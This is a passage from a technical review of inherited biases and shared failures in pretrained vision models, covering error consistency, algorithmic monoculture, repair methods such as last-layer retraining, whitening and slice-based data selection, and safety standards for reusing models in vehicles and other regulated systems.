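In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect on predictions directly. Sharma used RETFound, an encoder pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. Sharma tested it first with the encoder frozen and then after fine-tuning the last four of its 24 blocks. To see whether the model relied on age, Sharma calculated the correlation between age and the glaucoma score among eyes without glaucoma. Sharma measured accuracy as AUC on all eyes.

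| Dataset | AUC, frozen | AUC, fine-tuned | Correlation with age, frozen | Correlation with age, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, 420 eyes | 0.83 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.26 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ODIR-5K, 6,713 eyes | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning nearly doubled the correlation with age but barely changed the AUC, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. When Sharma compared diseased and healthy eyes of similar age, the fine-tuned model's AUC was about 0.10 lower than on all eyes, while the frozen model's was 0.04 lower. On ODIR-5K, the drop was about 0.01 both before and after fine-tuning, so the gain in accuracy there was genuine.

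The healthy people in PAPILA are younger than the patients, so age helps a model predict the diagnosis. In ODIR-5K, age is only weakly associated with glaucoma. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning preserves or strengthens a spurious correlation when it helps predict the labels in the new data. But PAPILA is also much smaller, and Sharma points out that the experiment cannot separate the effect of dataset size from that of the age correlation. Some of the reliance on age may also have been learned from PAPILA rather than inherited from RETFound.

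### A small difference in position bias

Photographers tend to centre the main object, so a network trained on photographs can learn to rely on where things are in the picture. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (Bruintjes and van Gemert, 2025) measures this reliance by estimating how much of a network's output depends on the position of the image patches and how much on their content. A small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored about 0.2, where 0 would mean that position had no influence.

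The researchers fine-tuned this network on several datasets and compared the results with networks trained from scratch on the same datasets. The fine-tuned networks relied on position slightly less. This is at most weak evidence that fine-tuning removes an inherited bias, because the researchers did not compare the fine-tuned networks with the original network before fine-tuning. Each network was also trained only once, so the slight difference could be chance.

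Position bias can be useful. One of the datasets tests whether a network can read the middle digit in photographs of house numbers, which is impossible if it ignores position. Bruintjes and van Gemert suggest that the fine-tuned networks may have had difficulty adjusting to what each new dataset required.

### What a frozen encoder passes on

The clearest recent evidence of inherited errors comes from models reused with their weights frozen. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten encoders for microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves visible traces of where an image was made. For nine of the ten encoders, the 50 images with the closest embeddings to a given image shared its medical centre more often than its cancer type.

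The researchers then classified each image by its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. If the medical centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it was more than 95% among the closest neighbours.

Fine-tuning can reduce an inherited sensitivity when it is designed to do so. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to differences in staining and scanning. On an index where higher values mean that tissue type matters more than medical centre, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Part of the test used images from five centres absent from the fine-tuning data. The improvement was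 uneven, and the older encoder Phikon reached only 0.63.

Multimodal models also often reuse a frozen encoder, by training a connector to translate its output for a language model. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built ten such systems from ten versions of CLIP that were about equally accurate but differed in the strength of their biases related to attributes such as gender and skin tone. They trained each system in the same way to describe images and answer questions about them, then compared its biases with those of the CLIP version it used. None of the 28 correlations between the two sets of biases was statistically significant.

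Their explanation is that training makes the systems more alike, because the connectors all learn from the same large set of images and must produce output that suits the same language model. The average similarity between the ten models' embeddings rose from 0.940 before this training to 0.994 after it, where 1 means identical. A frozen encoder therefore does not always pass on its particular biases if the components after it are flexible enough and trained on enough data.

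However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61. Correlations also measure only whether differences between the encoders carry over. If all ten versions of CLIP had the same flaw, it could carry over to all ten systems without producing any correlation.

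## Do different pretrained models fail on the same images?

Different models fail on the same images far more often than they would by chance, even when their weights come from different publishers. This makes a second model less useful as a backup against flaws in the first, because a backup helps only when it correctly handles an image that the first model gets wrong.

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and brakes if either one finds someone. Each detector misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

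$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 2.6% (0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475). The second detector then catches about half of the pedestrians the first one misses, instead of 95%. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 5%.

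### Error consistency

Two accurate models agree on most images by chance, simply because both are usually right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and fail independently, they are both right or both wrong on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

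of the images. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than chance, and a $\kappa$ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. The two pedestrian detectors would agree on 90.5% of pedestrians by chance and on 95.25% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.5. When two models have the same error rate, $\kappa$ always equals the correlation between their failures.

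Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet-trained convolutional networks with people who classified the same images. On silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, the networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other. The highest agreement score, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth (121 and 18 layers). The researchers warned that combining several such networks may help less than developers hope.

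### Effective pool size

For more than two models, a useful summary is the effective pool size. Suppose $M$ models have equally variable failures with an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$. If one model's failures have variance $\sigma^2$, the share of models that fail on an image has variance $\sigma^2[1+(M-1)\rho]/M$. For $M_{\text{eff}}$ independent models, it would be $\sigma^2/M_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

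$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind soon adds little, because at this correlation even a thousand would count as less than two.

The effective size measures how steady the pool's average is, so it doesn't give the chance that all its members fail together. Treating the two pedestrian detectors, which have an effective size of 1.33, as 1.33 independent detectors would suggest that both miss the same 1.8% of pedestrians (0.05 to the power of 1.33), but the true figure is 2.6%. A team that relies on a backup should therefore count joint failures as well.

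### Eleven encoders on five medical tasks

The most detailed test of pretrained encoders is CoFailMed, an audit that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They used 11 public encoders, including two versions each of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, to outline structures in medical images. They froze each encoder and trained four small output layers on it that differed only in their random seed. They scored each outline by its Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect outline scores 1.

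To compare degrees of relatedness, they added six more encoders from the same families. For this larger set of encoders, the table shows the average correlation between two models' Dice scores across the test images. The last column gives the average effective size of pools of four different encoders from the original 11.

| Task | Test images | Same checkpoint | Same family, different checkpoint | Different families | Effective size of four |
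|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps in the bowel | 120 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
| Left ventricle of the heart | 977 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| Brain tumours | 3,365 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.83 |
| Optic cup | 95 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.42 |
| Optic disc | 95 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 2.92 |

(The optic disc is the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the cup is the hollow at its centre.)

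The near-perfect correlations within a checkpoint are partly a result of the experiment's design. Each output layer is a linear classifier, and training one repeatedly on the same frozen features produces almost the same classifier each time. Different systems built by two companies on one checkpoint would probably differ more. The columns for different checkpoints are more informative. They show that failures become somewhat more independent with a new encoder, but much less than you would expect from the number of models.

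Choosing a backup model with an unrelated encoder would still cut joint failures by roughly a fifth to a half. Pairs of models that shared a checkpoint, or came from the two closely related DINOv2 releases, failed together 1.26 times as often as other pairs on polyps and 2.07 times as often on the optic disc.

Choi and colleagues also simulated careful model selection. They used half of the test data to choose the best encoder from each family, kept the best four, and measured their effective size on the other half. In 1,400 such trials across seven tasks, the four encoders had an effective size below two 65% of the time. This happened in every trial on polyps but in only 2% of trials on the optic disc, so a team cannot assume that a pool that works well for one task will work well for another.

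### What counts as a failure

The effective sizes depend on a relative definition of failure. Choi and colleagues pooled all the models' scores on a task and counted the worst third as failures. The cutoff was a Dice score of 0.52 for the optic cup and 0.86 for the disc. A disc outline that scores 0.85 therefore counts as a failure, though it may be good enough for many purposes.

With a fixed cutoff of 0.85 for every task, the average effective sizes ranged from 1.87 to 3.00, still well below four. But the researchers calculated an effective size only when every model in the pool had at least five failures and five successes, and only 16% of optic cup pools met this condition at that cutoff.

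The same condition affects the most encouraging result in the table, the effective size of 2.92 on the optic disc. The encoder BiomedCLIP failed on at most one of the 95 images, so that figure describes only pools without it. A hospital would presumably want BiomedCLIP, and would gain more from its accuracy than from the diversity of the other encoders.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to rare failures. The researchers repeated the analysis for the worst quarter and the worst half of scores, and the correlations between different encoders showed no consistent trend. But a pedestrian detector that misses 5% of people has a much lower failure rate than any of these cutoffs.

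### Fine-tuning can make models more alike

Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned all 11 encoders on two of the tasks, using two learning rates. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step.

| Task | Training | Correlation, same starting point | Correlation, different starting points | Failure cutoff | Effective size of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Frozen | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
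| Polyps | Fine-tuned, higher rate | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| Polyps | Fine-tuned, lower rate | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.55 |
| Optic cup | Frozen | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 2.42 |
| Optic cup | Fine-tuned, higher rate | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| Optic cup | Fine-tuned, lower rate | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1.75 |

(Here "same starting point" includes pairs of the two DINOv2 versions, which is why the frozen correlations are lower than in the previous table.)

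Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between related and unrelated models on both tasks, but this does not help someone looking for a backup model. On the optic cup, the gap shrank because unrelated models became more alike, and the effective size fell by about 0.7. On polyps, the effective size did not change significantly. Using a larger output network with frozen encoders had a similar effect on the optic cup, raising the correlation between unrelated encoders from 0.31 to 0.64.

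Fine-tuning left fewer bad outlines, and those that remained were concentrated on the same images. The failure cutoff for the optic cup rose from 0.52 to about 0.78 because the outlines improved, so many of the "failures" after fine-tuning would have counted as successes before it. The results therefore don't mean that fine-tuning made joint failures more common in absolute terms.

### Algorithmic monoculture

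In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They compare it to farming a single crop, which one disease can wipe out, and prove that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is more accurate. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next person on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm's choice. Its own ranking would be less accurate but would assess the remaining candidates independently. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better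 people overall if neither used it. The proof depends on the firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't apply directly to pedestrian detectors.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a pretrained model. It focuses on people whom every system fails, and divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For the pedestrian detectors, this ratio is 2.6% divided by 0.25%, or about 10.

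Commercial products show the same pattern. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined services from Google, Microsoft and Face++ that guess emotions from photographs of faces. Many psychologists dispute that faces reveal emotions reliably, but the services can still be compared. On one dataset, the three services were wrong on 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% of the images. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on about 1.6% of the images, but they were all wrong on 6.6%.

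Waiting for better models may not help these people much. Toups and colleagues tracked commercial image, text and speech services from 2020 to 2022. When a service improved, cases that all its competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but, on average, only 10% of the errors it did fix.

Shared failures can also be concentrated in one group of images. In a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, two published classifiers both failed on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The joint failures of two dermatologists showed no such difference by skin colour.

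### Multimodal models that miss the same question

Multimodal models from competing companies also share many of their errors. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) gave 17,056 multiple-choice questions about photographs to GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku, small models that newer ones have since overtaken. They counted a question as missed only if the model got it wrong all three times it was asked.

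In each pair, both models missed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one of them missed. If two models miss equally many questions, each misses about half of the questions the other misses. Their errors would overlap this much by chance only if each model missed about half of all the questions, and these models missed fewer.

When two models missed the same question, GPT-5 assigned both errors the same reason in 71% to 76% of cases, choosing from a list of 12 that included counting, recognition and spatial relations. This is limited evidence that the models fail in the same way, because GPT-5 saw the question before assigning a reason, and a wrong answer to "how many?" will usually go under counting whichever model gave it. Some reasons are also probably much more common than others, which would produce a good deal of agreement by chance.

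Hou and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the image and question alone, which questions each of three models would miss, and it reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.81. A version that shared most of its weights across the three models did about as well. So the errors depend largely on the image and question, not only on the model.

### Shared weights, shared data or hard images?

Shared weights clearly explain why models built on the same checkpoint fail together, but Choi and colleagues tested whether hard images could explain it instead. They estimated each image's difficulty from the scores of half the encoder families, then removed its effect from the scores of the others. Related models' scores were still more correlated than unrelated models' scores, and the gap grew to about 0.7 on every task. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the correlation between unrelated encoders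 was then at most about 0.3. On polyps it had been 0.68 before the adjustment, so most of it came from image difficulty.

Experiments without any pretrained weights support this. When Choi and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50 from scratch, the correlation between the two designs was 0.78 on the heart task and 0.52 on the optic cup, which is close to the figure for fine-tuned encoders from different checkpoints. Contrary to their expectations, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained from scratch to detect earrings and necklaces on CelebA failed on the same people more consistently than models built on CLIP. Among the CLIP models, frozen reuse led to more shared failures than full fine-tuning.

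Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up the peculiarities of CelebA, their only source of data, while the models built on CLIP avoided this because CLIP's training was much broader. Tables of credit and census records gave them more direct evidence for the influence of shared data. Models trained on the same records generally shared more failures than models trained on separate samples from the same source, although the two groups were nearly identical in accuracy. The difference in shared failures disappeared as the samples grew.

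In medical imaging, shared data may matter more than the choice of encoder. Choi and colleagues trained five models for the optic cup with nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures its own networks, giving each model a different but overlapping part of the training images. These models were much more accurate than the frozen encoders, but the five counted as only 1.26. Three released models for outlining abdominal organs, from the systems TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator, counted as 1.07 on CT scans and 1.27 on MRI scans. The sharing here is less obvious, since MRSegmentator's developers prepared some of its training labels with TotalSegmentator's help.

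Other evidence suggests that shared failures come from the images themselves. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) report that all the convolutional networks they tested got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images right and the same 11.5% wrong, whatever their design or training method. People could predict which of these two groups an image belonged to with 81.4% accuracy. The 11.5% excludes known label errors, but Volkov and colleagues found many wrong labels in their 2026 relabelling, so some of these apparent failures may still be due to wrong labels. Wrong labels may also partly explain why most models in the ImageNet-X comparison did poorly on certain attributes.

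The clearest case of very different models failing on the same inputs comes from an aerial image of farmland. The image is hyperspectral: each pixel records brightness at 204 wavelengths, which helps to tell crops apart. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten kinds of model, from a random forest to a transformer, on 39,191 test pixels. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five runs. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on pixels that all ten missed came from mistaking one particular class for another. Blurred borders between fields cannot explain this, because the two classes never lie next to each other in the scene. Shared weights cannot explain it either, because the researchers had excluded the only pretrained model. They concluded that the two classes look too similar in the recorded wavelengths. However, all ten models learned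 from the same training pixels.

Images that are hard for models are not always hard for people. Toups and colleagues found that the emotion services failed together more often on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but also on some that nearly all the labellers agreed about. In the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, the consistency between ResNet-50's errors and people's errors on pictures with conflicting shape and texture was only 0.07, compared with 0.33 between one person and another. On skin lesions, by contrast, the cases that were hard for the classifiers were also hard for dermatologists. When both dermatologists were right, the two classifiers failed together no more often than chance would predict.

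The influence of training data is difficult to separate from that of hard images, since an image can be hard because every model's training data lacked similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks allow equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so shared failures are not inevitable. But a second checkpoint fine-tuned on the same images may rarely disagree with the first. If the image lacks the necessary information, as Faghih and colleagues believe of their farmland pixels, a backup model needs data from a different sensor.

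## How well do repairs work?

A second model that fails on the same images as the first adds little as a backup, so a team may do better to repair the model it already has. The smallest repairs change only the output layer and leave the pretrained encoder unchanged. Larger repairs continue training the whole network on carefully chosen images.

### Retraining the last layer

A network can fail on a slice even though its encoder has captured the information needed to classify it correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, with 95% of the birds on a matching background. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was at least 93.7% on both kinds of bird. A network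 trained on balanced backgrounds did only slightly better, at 94.7%. The encoder had learned to recognise the birds, but the output layer gave too much weight to the background.

Their repair keeps the encoder fixed and replaces the output layer with one trained on a small set in which all four groups are equally common. They build this set from validation data by keeping every image in the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, since there are few images relative to the number of features. They sample and train this way for ten random draws and average the weights.

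The table shows the results on Waterbirds and on a CelebA task, recognising blond hair.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

These gains roughly match those of Group DRO, an older method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the worst-performing group and needs group labels for every training image.

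The repair lowers average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, by about four points. On CelebA, the group with the lowest accuracy before the repair was presumably blond men, who make up about 1% of the photographs. If so, among 1,000 faces the repair would prevent about four errors on blond men and add about 44 on everyone else. The repair is worthwhile only if that group is much more common where the model is reused, or if errors on it are much more serious.

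The user must also know which attribute causes the failure and have labels for it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) stresses that the method needs a balanced set free of the spurious correlation. And the repair cannot add information that the encoder lacks. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the answer in every training image, a new output layer could not reliably separate cars from trucks.

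Results on ImageNet were more modest. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture, whereas people rely mostly on shape. On images where the two conflict, a ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on a mixture of ordinary images and images with altered textures raised this to 30.6%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 74.5%. A whole network trained on the altered images alone followed shape 81.4% of the time, but its ImageNet accuracy was 60.3%.

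### Whitening the features first

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, present a repair to the same layer that needs no group labels. Their starting point is a penalty on large weights, which most logistic regressions include. If a feature varies widely between images, a small weight is enough to give it a large influence, so the penalty favours such features. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the encoder's output along direction $j$, and $v_j$ the effect on the prediction of moving one standard deviation in that direction. The penalty is then

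$$\tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $\tau$ sets its strength. If the background has a variance of 100 and the shape of the bird a variance of 1, relying on the background costs a hundredth as much for the same effect.

Whitening removes this advantage. It centres the encoder's outputs, rotates them to make them uncorrelated, and rescales each direction to a variance of 1. The user then fits the output layer as usual on the ordinary training data.

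On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with fitting the same layer without it. Worst-group accuracy also improved significantly on CelebA. Results were similar with a newer encoder, a vision transformer pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO. Whitening before last-layer retraining on balanced data helped further on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. In this version of Waterbirds, the smallest validation group has 13 images, so each balanced set contains at most 52 images.

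Any loss of accuracy on other images is harder to judge. Holstege and colleagues report an average that weights every group equally, and it rose on both datasets. But this weighting makes blond men a quarter of the CelebA score, so the average could rise even if the model made more errors on a typical set of photographs.

Whitening also relies on the spurious features being the ones with high variance. It brought no significant improvement on a text task where this may not hold. It can also amplify noise when there are about as many images as features, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances to limit this. Still, whitening takes little compute, so it is worth trying whenever a team reuses a frozen encoder, provided the team checks the result on its own slices.

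Language models can make even smaller changes to the output layer. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026), agents received a request, such as fixing a misclassified subgroup, along with a few example images, and edited the weights without any training. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, report that these agents nearly always added a single pattern to the output layer, scaled differently for each class. Even these small edits lowered accuracy by three to four points.

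### Adding images that match a slice

A team that doesn't know the attribute in advance can search for slices where the model fails, then train it on more images like those. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates the whole process.

HiBug2 first uses a multimodal GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as sharpness. The GPT model compares pairs of images to find differences within the dataset, and also suggests features that could make one class look like another. It lists possible tags for each attribute, extends the list after seeing some of the images, and then tags every image. This takes about half an hour for 10,000 images with 50 parallel requests.

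HiBug2 starts its search with single tags and adds one at a time. Like SliceLine, it rules out narrower slices in advance. It drops any slice with fewer than ten images, along with all its narrower versions, which made the search for four-tag slices about 510 times as fast as checking every combination. Finally, it removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice containing it.

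Chen and colleagues counted a slice as a failure if performance was at least 20 points below average. They found 1,086 such slices for a ResNet-18 that sorted pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. Many may be due to chance, because the model's accuracy was about 71%, which gives the accuracy measured on a slice of ten images a standard error of about 14 points.

To repair a model, HiBug2 tags a pool of new images and selects those that belong to the slices where the model performs worst. Chen and colleagues compared this with adding the same number of random images.

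| Task | Images added | Score before | Random images | HiBug2's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body poses | 1,241 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

(The scores are accuracy for bears and average precision for the other two tasks.)

Over half of the gain on bears comes from adding more data of any kind. HiBug2's remaining advantage of 2.2 points amounts to five or six images in a test set of 250. Random images hardly helped detection, so the case for choosing images by slice is stronger there. But all these scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't measure how much the worst slices improved.

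Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a slice in a smaller experiment. They fine-tuned the bear classifier on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, then measured its accuracy on three groups: matching images, images from error slices that shared one of the two tags, and images from those that shared neither.

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
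| Slices that share one tag | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The improvement on overlapping slices suggests that one weakness can cause errors on several slices, so a team may not need to fix hundreds of slices separately. However, both figures for the repaired slice are multiples of one eighth, so it may have contained as few as 16 images. All 20 training pictures also showed teddy bears, so the classifier may just have become more likely to answer "teddy bear", which would help on other teddy bears and cause errors on real bears. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss on the remaining slices to overfitting. Including ordinary pictures of all five classes in the fine-tuning would probably reduce it, and rebalancing the fine-tuning data, as Wang and Russakovsky did, serves a similar purpose.

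### When moving a model has damaged it

Some apparent weaknesses of a published checkpoint come from errors in moving it to a new system. The new software may supply the colour channels in reverse order, store part of the weights with their axes swapped, or shift the list of class names by one. The model still runs and gives plausible answers, often with no error message, but it can lose anywhere from a few points of accuracy to nearly all of it.

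Such a fault could easily look like a systematic failure. Reversing the channels swaps red and blue, which changes a ripe tomato completely but barely affects a grey pavement. A team running a slice search might then conclude that the model is weak on red objects and collect thousands of pictures of them. In the segmentation model that Li and colleagues tested, reversed colours reduced the score by less than a tenth, a drop that a team could mistake for the normal effect of new data.

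The best safeguard is to compare the converted model with the original before any audit. Li and colleagues note that comparing the weights, and the outputs on a few inputs, locates most conversion errors. The comparison should start from the same image files and end with the final labels or boxes, because a test on already processed images would miss faults in the processing. The two models' results should differ only by rounding. If they differ by more, comparing the layers in order shows where the difference begins.

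If the original is unavailable, some networks contain a partial substitute. Many convolutional networks store the variance that each channel's values had during training. If $v_{\ell,c}$ is the stored variance for channel $c$ in layer $\ell$, and $\hat v_{\ell,c}$ the variance on new images, the layer's deviation is

$$d_\ell=\operatorname*{median}_{c}\left|\log\frac{\hat v_{\ell,c}}{v_{\ell,c}}\right|$$

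A sudden jump in variance from one layer to the next suggests a fault nearby. New kinds of image can also change the variances, so a jump is worth investigating but doesn't prove there is a fault.

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could repair such faults without the original. They planted faults in four public checkpoints: a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16, the segmentation model DeepLabV3 and the detector Faster R-CNN. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could read and edit all the weights but could run the model only 50 times, on a few hundred images per run. In most cases, it did not know whether there was a fault. For reversed colours, the exact repair is to swap the first layer's weights for red and blue. (A team that controls the image software can correct the order there instead.)

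The agent restored at least 80% of the lost performance in 123 of 162 damaged models. It left all 21 undamaged models unchanged, and no edit noticeably lowered a score. Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images worked much less well. It recovered only 18% of the accuracy that the ResNet-50 had lost to reversed colours, and it lowered the accuracy of undamaged classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points.

However, a simpler tool is often sufficient. A script that Li and colleagues wrote after studying the agent's solutions repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, while the agent repaired 33. On five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four, but the researchers had chosen those faults because the script did not cover them.

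The agent wrongly declared 12 damaged models sound. Nine involved the ViT-B/16, which stores no variances, and three involved the detector, whose stored variances do not match its behaviour. When the researchers supplied reference values for the ViT-B/16, the agent missed no faults. The agent also tended to stop after finding one fault, even when the model had a second.

### Planted failures and real ones

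The evidence for most of these repairs comes from failures that researchers planted or chose in advance.

| Repair | Failure tested | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining, whitening | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Planted |
| Last-layer retraining, whitening | Blond men in CelebA | Real photographs, but researchers chose the attribute in advance |
| Last-layer retraining | Reliance on texture in ImageNet models | Not planted, but measured on altered images |
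| HiBug2's image selection | Slices of bears, body poses, cars and pedestrians | Found by a search of real images |
| Weight repair by an agent | Reversed colours, altered weights and similar faults | Planted |

LADDER's repair experiments on chest drains also dealt with a real failure. Of the repairs in the table, only HiBug2's started from failures that a search had found. HiBug2 measured the effect on a repaired slice only for the teddy bears. Its detection test included pedestrians, but Chen and colleagues did not report whether the detector improved on the pedestrians it had handled worst.

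None of these studies tried to repair the ViT-B/16 that missed women in hats. A first test that needs little compute would be to retrain the last layer on ImageNet pictures and CelebA photographs of people with and without hats. If that failed even with plenty of examples, the encoder would probably need further training.

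## What evidence does a safety-relevant system need before it reuses a model?

Whether a detector is safe enough to install depends on where it will run. A detector that misses people in snow might be acceptable in a tunnel. The evidence has to match the conditions of use, so a team that downloads its model from a hub will usually have to collect most of that evidence itself.

### The operational design domain in a safety argument

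The operational design domain of a pedestrian detector might be defined as city streets at speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night, in rain but not snow. A safety argument connects this definition to evidence. It starts with a claim, such as "the detector finds pedestrians reliably enough throughout this domain", and breaks it into narrower claims about night, rain or half-hidden pedestrians. Test results have to support each narrower claim. The argument also includes its assumptions, such as a clean camera lens.

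If the evidence for one of the narrower claims is weak, the team can collect more data or add a safeguard that does not depend on the detector. It can also shrink the domain, which is often the cheapest option but works only for conditions the operator can recognise and control. For example, a railway can forbid use of the system at night, but it cannot ensure that every worker remembers to wear a reflective vest.

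Slices defined by the domain's own attributes fit directly into a safety argument. But Gannamaneni and colleagues point out that few image datasets have labels that match a domain description, and that labelling a large one by hand takes too much time and money. The description can also omit the attribute that matters, as the lists in the photo audits omitted reflective clothing.

### Standards for vehicles and aircraft

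For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component, while ISO 21448, from 2022, covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation. A detector that misses people in dark clothing has not malfunctioned, so its failure falls under ISO 21448.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. ISO already lists it as due for revision. It has a full chapter on data, which in the August 2024 draft covers datasets from safety analysis through design, verification and validation to maintenance.

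The draft sets no general pass mark. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Each project has to build its own safety argument, so a carmaker has to decide for itself how many images of each slice are enough.

Guidance on pretrained models seems thin. The document's scope includes a trained model inside a vehicle, whoever trained it. But according to the draft's table of contents, only about a page covers transfer learning, the adaptation of a pretrained model to a new task. That page is in an annex that offers advice rather than requirements.

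The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance on machine learning in 2023. Gannamaneni and colleagues list it among the works that stress complete, high-quality data. Most of these works judge the data against an operational design domain. Detailed legal requirements for AI in aviation are still to come.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, including that the data be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but it does not specify a number of images.

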